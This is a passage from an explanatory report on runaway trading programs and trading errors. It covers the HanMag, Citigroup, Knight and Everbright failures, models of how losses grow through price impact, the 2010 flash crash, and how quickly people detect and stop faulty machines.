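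The 143 seconds ran from the first error to the system's shutdown, according to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. HanMag stopped its program about 19 times faster than Knight did, but still lost more than twice what the firm was worth. The same Korea Exchange executive, quoted in PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025), said HanMag was one of the few firms in the market without an automated kill switch. He also said the firm was already short of capital and its managers were urging traders to put profit ahead of the risk rules.

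HanMag asked the exchange to withhold payment, but the exchange paid the other parties the next day from a fund that all its members paid into. An exchange official told the Financial Times that HanMag had formally applied to cancel only one order. That order had lost 550 million won, less than the 1 billion won minimum for cancellation. The other party would also have had to agree.

Most of the firms that gained from the error gave the money back, but Cassia Capital, a hedge fund that had made about 36 billion won, did not. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee sued the fund and lost in South Korea's Supreme Court in 2023. The courts held that HanMag had been grossly negligent. They also found that Cassia had placed many of its orders before the market opened and had traded the same way on other days, so it was not clear that the fund had spotted the error and exploited it.

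Other brokers paid for much of HanMag's mistake. All members of the exchange's derivatives market lost part of their contributions to the fund, while the exchange paid nothing, according to *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*. The exchange won a claim against the bankrupt firm for 41.1 billion won but recovered only 3.4 billion.

### Citigroup's mistyped order

Citigroup's failure began with a human error, so the algorithm was not strictly a runaway program. The case is still worth studying because two British regulators traced the order through every control it met. Most of this account comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms.

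On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. One of the two tools for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order management system. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of the share index instead of the box for the basket's value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

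The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were hard blocks, pre-trade limits that a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with a single click. One soft block should have displayed the total value of the basket, but it showed only that the value was unavailable for lack of market data. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window to confirm a sale of about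 $196 billion.

*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, compares the list of warnings to the terms and conditions on a website and suggests that the list's design may have taught traders to dismiss it. This is plausible for the 711 warnings but less convincing for the final window, which clearly showed the wrong total.

The FCA's figures show how much each stage removed:

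| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The orders that passed the first two checks went to an algorithm designed to spread sales over the day and obtain roughly the average market price. It started selling at 8:56:40. Automatic controls then suspended most of the orders, but one of the controls was too loose and caught only eight. It halted sales of a stock after the price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

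By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Linklaters notes that automated systems blocked 95% of the order. The other $24.6 billion was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The algorithm's slow pace appears to have been the most important remaining protection, although its purpose was to get a good price. If the trader had chosen to sell everything immediately, the loss would probably have been much larger.

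The staff responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The team that normally monitored these orders had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because of planned leave. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. It noticed the market falling, but looked for the cause by phoning other desks and reading the news. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

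The trader found the mistake by chance. At 9:07 they opened a risk report that should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. They needed several attempts to cancel the order.

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London added one 11 days after the error. The FCA is clearly right about this order, but a $4 billion limit, almost 70 times the intended sale, would miss smaller errors. A trader who added one zero too many would have created a $580 million basket, which would have passed the New York limit and triggered mostly soft warnings.

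The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, which was more than it had lost on the trades.

### Why some firms survived

The table compares the four cases with Knight.

| Firm | Duration | Loss | How it stopped | Completed trades cancelled | Loss relative to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, August 2012 | About 45 minutes | $461.1 million | By Knight or the NYSE (accounts differ) | Only in six stocks | About 30% of equity, on the first estimate of the loss |
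| Everbright, August 2013 | Two seconds of faulty orders, shutdown about two minutes later | Penalty of 523 million yuan | Trader shut it down as the exchange called | None | Penalty equal to about 5% of the money raised in its 2009 flotation |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Under an hour | Tens of millions of dollars, according to an unnamed source | Not stated in the SEC's announcement | Many | Negligible |
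| HanMag, December 2013 | 143 seconds | 46.2 billion won | System shutdown | None by the exchange, but most firms returned their gains | About 230% of equity |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Almost 14 minutes | $48 million | Trader cancelled the order | None reported | Negligible |

The durations are not strictly comparable, because Goldman's orders spent most of their time waiting for the market to open, while HanMag's were losing money almost from the start. Everbright's figure in the loss column is a penalty, and the amount raised in its flotation is only a rough guide to its capital.

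Even so, the size of the firm matters. Goldman and Citigroup could easily absorb losses of tens of millions of dollars. HanMag lost $43 million, about as much as Citigroup, and the loss destroyed the firm.

A firm with less capital than Goldman may survive a trading error only if the exchange cancels the trades. HanMag sold options for a small fraction of their market price, so an exchange with the power to cancel such trades could have undone most of the loss. Goldman also traded options at absurd prices, but on American exchanges, which had that power. The comparison is weak evidence that cancellations save firms, because Goldman would have survived without them.

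A smaller case gives a better idea of how much money cancelling trades can save. In February 2019, a bug that had been in Credit Suisse's market-making software since 2013 caused it to offer options in Hong Kong at prices meant for contracts that expired a year earlier. According to Webb-site's *Credit Suisse fined HK$2.1m for software cock-up* (2020), 7,837 of the resulting trades were later cancelled. The other 205 cost the bank $307,000, or about $1,500 each. If the cancelled trades had stood and lost the same amount on average, the total loss would have been about $12 million.

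Knight got much less help because most of its trades were not priced badly enough to be cancelled. The Shanghai exchange's review of foreign cases reports that the NYSE cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the opening price. Knight had mostly bought and sold far too much at somewhat unfavourable prices. Its error was one of quantity, which then moved prices, although the Shanghai exchange classifies it as a price error.

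A firm is harder to rescue when its program trades too much at believable prices than when it trades at ridiculous ones, because an exchange can easily recognise a wrong price but cannot easily tell a mistaken order from a large one that somebody intended. Each of Everbright's orders complied with the rules on price and size. The Shanghai exchange pointed out that they looked much like 100,000 customers each placing an order for 70,000 yuan.

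The Shanghai exchange let Everbright's trades stand partly because investors who had sold at high prices would have lost out, and partly because it had no precedent for choosing which trades to cancel. Chinese law also protected trades made under the exchange's rules.

South Korea changed its rules after HanMag's collapse. The Financial Services Commission's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014) proposed letting the exchange cancel dangerous trades without the other party's consent and charging a punitive fee to the firm that made the error. The fee is a good idea, since firms that expect a free rescue have less reason to check their software. The exchange also began to reject derivatives orders priced too far from the last trade, with a limit of 1% to 5% depending on the product. This limit is the better protection, because it prevents the bad trade and nobody has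 to decide afterwards who should pay for it. The Korea Times (2015) reported that the exchange was planning to extend its relief scheme to shares.

### Failures that never become public

The table is not a reliable basis for estimating how often trading programs fail or how much a typical failure costs. The Shanghai exchange remarked that mistaken trades, large and small, happen every day, but only the large and influential ones attract attention.

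Small failures sometimes become public because of a bigger one. In May 2018 a Citigroup desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. An exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The desk split the purchase into smaller orders and sent one for 2 million shares, but did not notice in time that the exchange had rejected the sale too. The purchase drove up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The PRA described this in 2024 as background to its penalty for the $444 billion basket. The SEC's order about Knight's much larger failure in 2012 also describes the firm's loss of October 2011.

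Faults that an automatic limit stops within a second are even less visible. If Citigroup's London desk had had the New York limit, the trader would have seen the order rejected and corrected the number. Citigroup would have avoided the loss, and the FCA would have had no case to bring. The New York limit may have stopped several such errors since 2013, or none, but there is no public count. Published cases come mostly from places where a limit was missing, too loose or switched off, so they make automatic limits look less effective than they are.

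The selection also distorts the apparent relationship between how long a failure lasts and how much money it loses. A two-minute failure becomes news only if it is extremely expensive or moves a whole market, as at HanMag and Everbright. A reader who compared only the published cases might conclude that stopping a program quickly makes little difference, because the failures that were stopped quickly and did no harm are missing from the comparison.

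Official findings take time, so recent failures are particularly hard to assess. The FCA and PRA published theirs two years after Citigroup's error. On 29 October 2026, some orders at IG Securities in Japan went through at unintended prices or were delayed for about two hours, according to LeapRate's *IG Securities Japan Order Fill Problem* (2026). Four days later the firm had not disclosed which customers were affected, and it is too early to tell whether a runaway program was the cause.

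## How fast losses grow while a faulty program runs

HanMag's program lost about $43 million in 143 seconds, or $300,000 a second, compared with an average of $170,000 a second at Knight and $58,000 at Citigroup. Knight still lost by far the most of the three, because its program ran for 45 minutes.

These averages come from the simplest model of a runaway program, in which the loss equals the loss rate multiplied by the response time. In this model, a firm that takes twice as long to stop its program loses twice as much. If losses compound, like unpaid interest on a debt, a slow response is far more expensive, and most of the damage happens near the end. Knight's losses probably followed a pattern between these two. The flash crash of 2010 came closer to compounding, although it involved thousands of traders and no known runaway program.

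### Knight's averages

The SEC gave totals for the whole failure, which lasted about 2,700 seconds. Dividing the totals by that time gives these averages:

| | Total | Average per second |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 1,480 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 147,000 |
| Gross position | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $170,000 |

At this pace, Knight would have passed the $2 million limit on its 33 Account in about 0.8 seconds. Nobody could have intervened that quickly, so only an automatic block could have enforced the limit. The size of the limit mattered much less than having such a block. Even a $200 million limit, 100 times higher, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds if enforced automatically, with an eventual loss of about $14 million.

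If a very alert employee had disconnected the router after one minute, Knight would have had a gross position of about $150 million and a loss of about $10 million. That loss would have been larger than the firm's loss in October 2011, but it would not have threatened Knight's survival.

These estimates are accurate only if Knight lost money at a constant rate, which is doubtful because the router's trading pace varied and each extra share probably cost Knight more than the one before.

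### Price impact and the square-root law

The cost per share rises because of price impact, which researchers have measured in many markets. The average result fits a short formula known as the square-root law:

price move ÷ daily volatility = c × √(quantity ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of the stock's price change in a day, daily volume is the number of shares usually traded in a day, and c is a constant, often a little below 1. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far.

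In the most thorough test, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used a record of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, supplied by the exchange's owner. Identifiers in the data let them follow each trader. They treated a trader's consecutive purchases of the same stock as pieces of one parent order, and did the same for sales. They then estimated the exponent, which is the power to which the quantity traded must be raised to best predict the price move. An exponent of 0.5 means the price move grows with the square root of the quantity, and an exponent of 1 means it grows in proportion to the quantity.

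Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether stocks really differed, Sato and Kanazawa simulated markets in which the exponent was exactly 0.5. The simulations produced the same average and nearly as much variation, so most of the differences between stocks were probably noise. The average was also close to 0.5 for 1,293 individual traders. The data showed no relationship between the exponent and the mix of large and small orders in each stock, although two older theories had predicted one.

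In other markets, researchers often do not know who placed each order. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) instead randomly assigned anonymous trades to 20 imaginary traders. The parent orders this produced still followed the square-root law in European index futures and Paris shares, over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes. The impact disappeared when the researchers randomly swapped buying and selling, which suggests that the method was not just measuring ordinary price movements.

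*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed parent orders in Apple shares over 178 trading days. A square-root curve fitted the data better than a straight line or a logarithm. The evidence is weaker than the Tokyo study's because it covers one heavily traded stock and the exponent was fixed at one half in advance. Correcting for bias lowered the estimate of c from 0.69 to 0.34, so the curve's scale is less certain than its shape.

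*The "double" square-root law* (2025), another study of Tokyo data, gives a reason to think that the law applies even to the orders Knight's router sent by mistake. It traces the effect to single child orders, each of which moves the price in proportion to the square root of its own size. The effect then fades with the square root of time, so after four minutes it is half of what it was after one. The paper argues that this should hold for any market order, because orders are anonymous. Prices might rise after large purchases because large investors tend to know something, but the traders on the other side of Knight's orders could not tell that these were a mistake rather than informed trades.

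The paper does not explain why a single order has a square-root effect. The fading is also hard to reconcile with the usual finding that traders cannot predict price changes from past orders.

If prices do fall back in this way once the buying stops, that helps explain how Knight lost money. Had its buying raised prices permanently, most of the shares it bought would have been worth more than it paid for them. While the router was running, anyone who valued Knight's positions at the latest price may therefore have seen a much smaller loss than the real one, or even a profit. This is a reason to prefer automatic limits on position size to limits on losses, which could take effect too late when a program is pushing prices in its own favour.

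### A revised estimate

If the price move grows with the square root of the quantity, the total extra cost grows with its 3/2 power. Suppose that buying Q shares raises the price by k × √Q. Adding up the extra cost of every share from the first to the last gives:

total extra cost = ⅔ × k × Q^(3/2)

The extra cost per share averages two-thirds of the final price rise, because the firm buys its early shares before the price has risen far. If it buys twice as many shares, its total extra cost is about 2.8 times as large.

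If Knight traded each stock at a constant pace, the quantities it traded grew in proportion to time, and its loss after t minutes would have been $460 million × (t ÷ 45)^(3/2). The table compares this with the straight-line model.

| Router stopped after | Straight-line model | Square-root model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $17 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $48 million |
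| 20 minutes | $204 million | $136 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | $460 million |
| 90 minutes | $920 million | $1.3 billion |

These figures are illustrations. Both models reproduce the actual loss at 45 minutes only because the calculation starts from it.

Under the square-root model, the first five minutes cost $17 million and the last five cost about $74 million. A quick stop therefore saves even more than the straight-line model suggests, and a late stop also saves more than it may seem to at the time. Employees who have spent half an hour looking for the cause have a stronger reason to disconnect the system than they had at the start.

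The largest uncertainty is how Knight's trading varied over time. The SEC did not publish minute-by-minute losses or positions. The flow of orders changed when staff removed the new code from seven servers, and trading volume on the NYSE rose until 9:58. If Knight's trading had started from almost nothing and grown steadily, its position after five minutes would have been 1/81 of the final one, instead of 1/9 at a constant pace, and the square-root model would put the five-minute loss at about $0.6 million instead of $17 million. A steady rise is not quite right either, since volume fell sharply after 9:58, but the example shows that the pace of trading can affect the estimate more than the choice of model does.

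Some of the loss arose later, when Knight sold the positions to Goldman Sachs at a discount. The discount probably grew with the size of the position, but there is no reason to expect it to follow the same 3/2 power. Selling a large position can be costly in itself. The economists Kyle and Obizhaeva studied several market crashes, including the one in January 2008, when world stock markets plunged while the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of index futures left by the rogue trader Jérôme Kerviel.

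The router also lost the spread on many trades. That loss is roughly the same on every share, so it fits the straight-line model. A loss made up of both parts would fall between the two columns.

The square-root law also describes investors who try to limit their impact, which Knight's router did not. With the Tokyo average for c, 0.84, an order for an entire day's volume would move a stock with 2% daily volatility by about 1.7%. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. If the whole loss came from price impact, prices must have moved by about 10% on average. Prices moved that far in 37 of the 154 stocks, but in about half of the 154, either the price moved by less than 5% or Knight accounted for less than a fifth of the trading, so price impact alone probably does not explain the loss. Still, the gap between 1.7% and 10% is so wide that the law in its usual form would have badly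 underestimated the damage. Prices probably react more strongly when a buyer is this impatient.

### Steady losses, rising costs and feedback

Strictly speaking, losses compound only when each loss helps to cause the next. Neither model involves this feedback. Costs can rise with the size of a position even if the program does not respond to them.

If a loss starts at $1,000 and doubles every minute, it reaches about $1 million after 10 minutes and $1 billion after 20. The table shows how much more a firm loses when it takes twice as long to respond.

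| Pattern | How the loss grows | Effect of doubling the response time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady accumulation | In proportion to time | Twice the loss |
| Rising cost | With the 3/2 power of time | 2.8 times the loss |
| Feedback | Doubles at regular intervals | About 1,000 times the loss, if it has already doubled ten times |

HanMag's losses probably grew at a nearly steady rate. Its program kept offering options at absurd prices, so each trade lost money regardless of how many had come before. If the rate was constant, HanMag lost all of its equity in about a minute.

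Knight, Everbright and Citigroup all pushed prices against themselves by trading too much, so rising costs fit their failures better than a feedback loop does. Knight's router did not react to prices or to its own losses. Knight's staff did create a kind of loop when their attempted repair spread the fault to more servers, but it could not have continued for long because Knight had only eight.

Feedback arises more easily when many traders respond to the same price. One example involves stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. When many investors set these orders at slightly different levels, a small fall sets off sales that push the price down to the next level, which sets off more sales.

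### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling for most of the day, amid worries about Greek government debt, when they began to fall much faster in the afternoon. The main official account is a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of trading records. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of the paper.

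The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit. The company had intended the sale, so this was not a runaway program.

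Fast traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs bought many of the futures contracts at first. The arbitrageurs also sold the corresponding shares or funds, which spread the selling to the stock market.

Kirilenko and colleagues analysed trades by more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders, which bought and sold constantly but kept their positions small. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups could therefore absorb only a small fraction of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell.

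Once the fast traders had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they began reselling contracts to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, about half of all E-mini trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined position. Trading volume was high even though few traders wanted to keep what they bought.

The algorithm sold more as volume rose, so every time the fast traders passed a contract along, they raised its next sales target. The 9% rule was meant to keep the sale in proportion to the market, but it counted contracts changing hands repeatedly the same way as lasting demand. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

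The fast traders did not have to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and the fast traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as on the three previous days, while the behaviour of slower market makers changed. Shortly before the price reached its lowest point, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. Because trading and prices influence each other, the study does not establish cause and effect, but it suggests that a strategy that is harmless on most days can still contribute to a crash.

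By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, told Congress that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second. Several traders caused this drop by selling only 1,100 contracts. The square-root law describes average conditions, so it is of little help when the order book is nearly empty, as it was then.

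The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders would carry the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading resumed with an auction like the one that opens each day. The price started to rise almost immediately, and by 2:55 it was back to where it had been before the sharp fall.

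Many individual shares kept falling after the futures market had started to recover. The price of Accenture, a consulting firm, went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then back to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The joint report attributes some of these falls to retail customers' stop-loss orders. This is the clearest example of feedback in the crash, because falling prices trigger these orders to sell, which can push prices lower.

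### Disagreements about the cause

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) brought a case against Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, for spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

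These admissions do not settle whether Sarao caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that he did. They examined the full order book, including orders that never led to a trade, and found many sell orders well away from the current price in the hour before the crash, which fits the allegations against Sarao. But on the days they sampled, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the current price had almost no relationship with later prices. They concluded that the Waddell & Reed sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash, although they could not rule out that some algorithms had reacted to the distant orders.

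CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, argued that trading there had remained orderly and that prices had swung much more widely in the largest fund tracking the same index. At the height of the crash, the E-mini's trading range within a minute was sometimes only a fifth of the fund's. This is useful evidence that the stock market was more disorderly, but it is less convincing as a defence of the futures market, where buyers had almost disappeared by 2:45:28.

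Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* emphasizes the connection between the two markets. Normally, when a large sale lowers the price of futures, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the equivalent shares elsewhere, which gives the seller indirect access to buyers in other markets (Menkveld, 2017). Unusually large price differences between markets suggested that this activity had broken down, leaving Waddell & Reed to rely on the few buyers in its own market. The study describes its evidence as suggestive and finds that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for the seller.

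Menkveld's explanation is compatible with the regulators' account. A large sale could have exhausted the nearby buyers, and weaker arbitrage could have kept others from replacing them. A program of the same size might therefore cause a modest price move on one day and a crash on another, which makes it hard for a firm to predict its loss rate from past trading.

The reason prices recovered is also in some doubt. The joint report credits the five-second pause with easing the pressure to sell and giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in the index fund had been increasingly delayed since about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have stayed away because they did not trust the data, and returned once they knew which prices were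 old.

Aldrich and colleagues described this idea as preliminary and suggested that the pause might have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. The timing still makes the pause the simpler explanation for the turn in the futures market, but one successful pause is weak evidence that five seconds will generally be enough.

### What kept the losses from growing further

A faulty program can keep losing money after it has used up its firm's equity, leaving others to bear the losses. HanMag's program continued for more than a minute after the firm had probably lost all its equity, and other members of the exchange had to cover part of the loss. If Knight lost about 30% of its equity in its 45-minute failure, it would have lost the rest by roughly 1 hour 40 minutes from the start on the square-root model, or 2 hours 25 minutes on the straight-line one. It would probably have had to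 stop earlier, because American brokers must keep a minimum amount of readily available capital. The SEC found that the failure caused Knight "significant net capital problems".

The number of willing buyers and sellers also limits how fast losses can grow, as it probably did for Everbright. But volume can rise during a failure. E-mini volume on the day of the flash crash was more than double the average of the previous three days, so a program limited to a fixed share of volume could have traded more than twice as much as it would have on an average day in that period.

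On either model, Knight would have run out of equity before noon, so the New York Stock Exchange's 4 p.m. close would have come too late to save it. A daily close offers even less protection in futures markets, since the E-mini trades around the clock except for a 15-minute maintenance break each day.

Trading halts are most useful against feedback, in which falling prices trigger more sales, because they give buyers time to return before prices fall again. They do much less against a program like Knight's, which sent orders regardless of price and could continue once trading resumed.

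## How long people take to notice, decide and stop a machine

Knight's senior staff saw unplanned positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the orders continued for about 45 minutes. In a laboratory, people take about a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a target on a screen, which is less than a ten-thousandth of Knight's response time.

Response time consists of detection, diagnosis, decision and action. Laboratory studies measure detection and action well but leave out nearly all of the diagnosis and decision, because participants know in advance what signal to expect and how to respond.

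### Reaction times in laboratories and cars

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button as quickly as possible each time a bull's-eye appeared, 120 times per person. The average reaction took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after subtracting equipment delays. The researchers used a separate finger-tapping test to estimate how long the movement took, and concluded that people needed about 131 milliseconds to detect the target. At its average pace, Knight's router completed more than 300 trades in 213 milliseconds.

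A simple choice adds a little time to a person's reaction. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, participants pressed the left or right arrow key to match an arrow on the screen. Younger people averaged 365 milliseconds and older people 414. These times are roughly 150 to 175 milliseconds longer than those of people of similar ages in the New Zealand study, although the equipment was different. Each further option adds less time than the one before, because decision time grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

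Partly self-driving cars provide a more realistic test, since the driver may be watching a video when the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis in the review, the average was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from earlier research, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, the average was only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, perhaps because people in real test cars watch the road more closely than people in simulators.

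Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer, so a car that allows only the average time will give some drivers too little. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* suggests that drivers differ much more in how long they take to regain control than in how quickly they first react. Its participants took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, and all did so within 5.55 seconds. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to get the car under control, and the slowest took 21.2 seconds.

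Some cars give far less warning than any of these drivers would need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars signalled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

### Where the minutes went in trading failures

A driver at least gets a request with a known meaning. Nobody at Knight, Everbright or Citigroup received one that they recognised, and their responses took minutes instead of seconds. The case reports allow a rough comparison:

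| Stage | Laboratory or car | Trading failures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.13 seconds for a target on a screen | Almost immediate at Knight, about 2 minutes at Everbright, about 10 minutes at Citigroup |
| Diagnosis | None needed | About 20 minutes at Knight to trace the orders to their source, on one account |
| Decision | 0.15 to 0.18 seconds to choose between two keys | No separate record |
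| Action | About 0.1 seconds to press a button, 3.9 seconds on average to regain control of a car | Up to 3.5 minutes at Citigroup, including the decision |

Citigroup spent most of its time detecting the problem. Once the trader opened the risk report, diagnosis was easy because the trader had entered the order and knew where to find it.

Knight detected the problem quickly but was slow to act on it. If Arab News was right that Knight found the source about 20 minutes after the open, the firm took about 25 more minutes to stop the orders, despite knowing roughly where they came from. The attempted repair may account for part of that time. An earlier alarm would therefore have helped Citigroup much more than Knight.

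### Warnings that people ignore

People do not always use the extra time that an early warning gives them. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over from an automated car better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have unnecessarily long. A driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and not respond. Long periods of passive monitoring can also cause mental fatigue, even in drivers who aren't sleepy, which makes it harder for them to work out what is happening on the road.

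Trading staff also get mostly false alarms, which may be why those at Knight did not act on the e-mails and those at Citigroup did not pass on the alerts. If only one alert in a thousand points to a real fault, someone who ignores every alert will be right 999 times out of 1,000.

Making the program more reliable can make this problem worse. Real faults become rarer, so a larger share of the alarms are false. Staff also have better reason to trust the program, although that trust is misplaced on the rare day when a real fault occurs.

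### Price jumps that last less than two seconds

Some market events are over before anyone could respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 12 per trading day. The work appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

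Its main claim is that the events change character when they are too short for people to react to. The sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size always reduces the frequency by the same factor. The power law stopped fitting when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and they interpret the change as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

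They explain it with a model of N traders who choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, each based on the last m price moves. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders act alike, much of their buying and selling cancels out, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of N. Programs that act within milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small. With m = 3 there are only 16 strategies, and 160 programs would average ten per strategy. Programs that share a strategy buy or sell together, so price swings grow in proportion to N. In a market with 100 times as many traders, swings would be ten times as large in the first case and 100 times as large in the second.

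The model is plausible, but the evidence for a transition at human reaction time is thin. The data include no events longer than 1.5 seconds, and events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The sample of slow events is therefore much smaller, which makes it easier for a power law to fit. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistics show the same change. The comparison with chess is weaker still, since recognising a checkmate differs from noticing a price move and placing an order. The paper suggests that people react faster to crashes than to spikes because most investors own shares, but this explanation seems to have been fitted to the result.

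Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four especially volatile months in 2008 and 2010. About 68% began with intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader buy or sell immediately on one exchange even if another is showing a better price, provided the trader also sends orders to take the shares on offer at the other exchanges' best prices. But US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so the rest of a large order could use up offers at worse prices on one exchange while better offers remained further down the order books of the others.

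On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then returned to their previous level. The fall consisted of 58 trades, 57 of them from sweep orders. Another 5% of the events began when an exchange automatically passed part of an order to its competitors and filled the rest itself at worse prices. The remaining 28% fit neither pattern.

Johnson and colleagues argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were as common as crashes, and a rule that applied only to falling prices could not explain the spikes. Their argument doesn't rule out the mechanism Golub and colleagues proposed, which works whether prices rise or fall.

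Later studies also suggest that interaction between programs is less important. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of events. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 events among 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 among 100 in 2021. The increase was partly due to American Airlines, which had 444 events on 28 January 2021, when investors who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back. In both years, the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events began, and the largest price jumps tended to involve few shares. This fits a temporary shortage of waiting orders better than a chain reaction among programs, although the researchers lacked full order-book data and do not rule out other causes.

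Prevention depends on the cause, because a firm can put a price limit on its own large order but cannot control how other firms' programs respond to one another. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, complains that most academics cannot afford the detailed data needed to study such questions.

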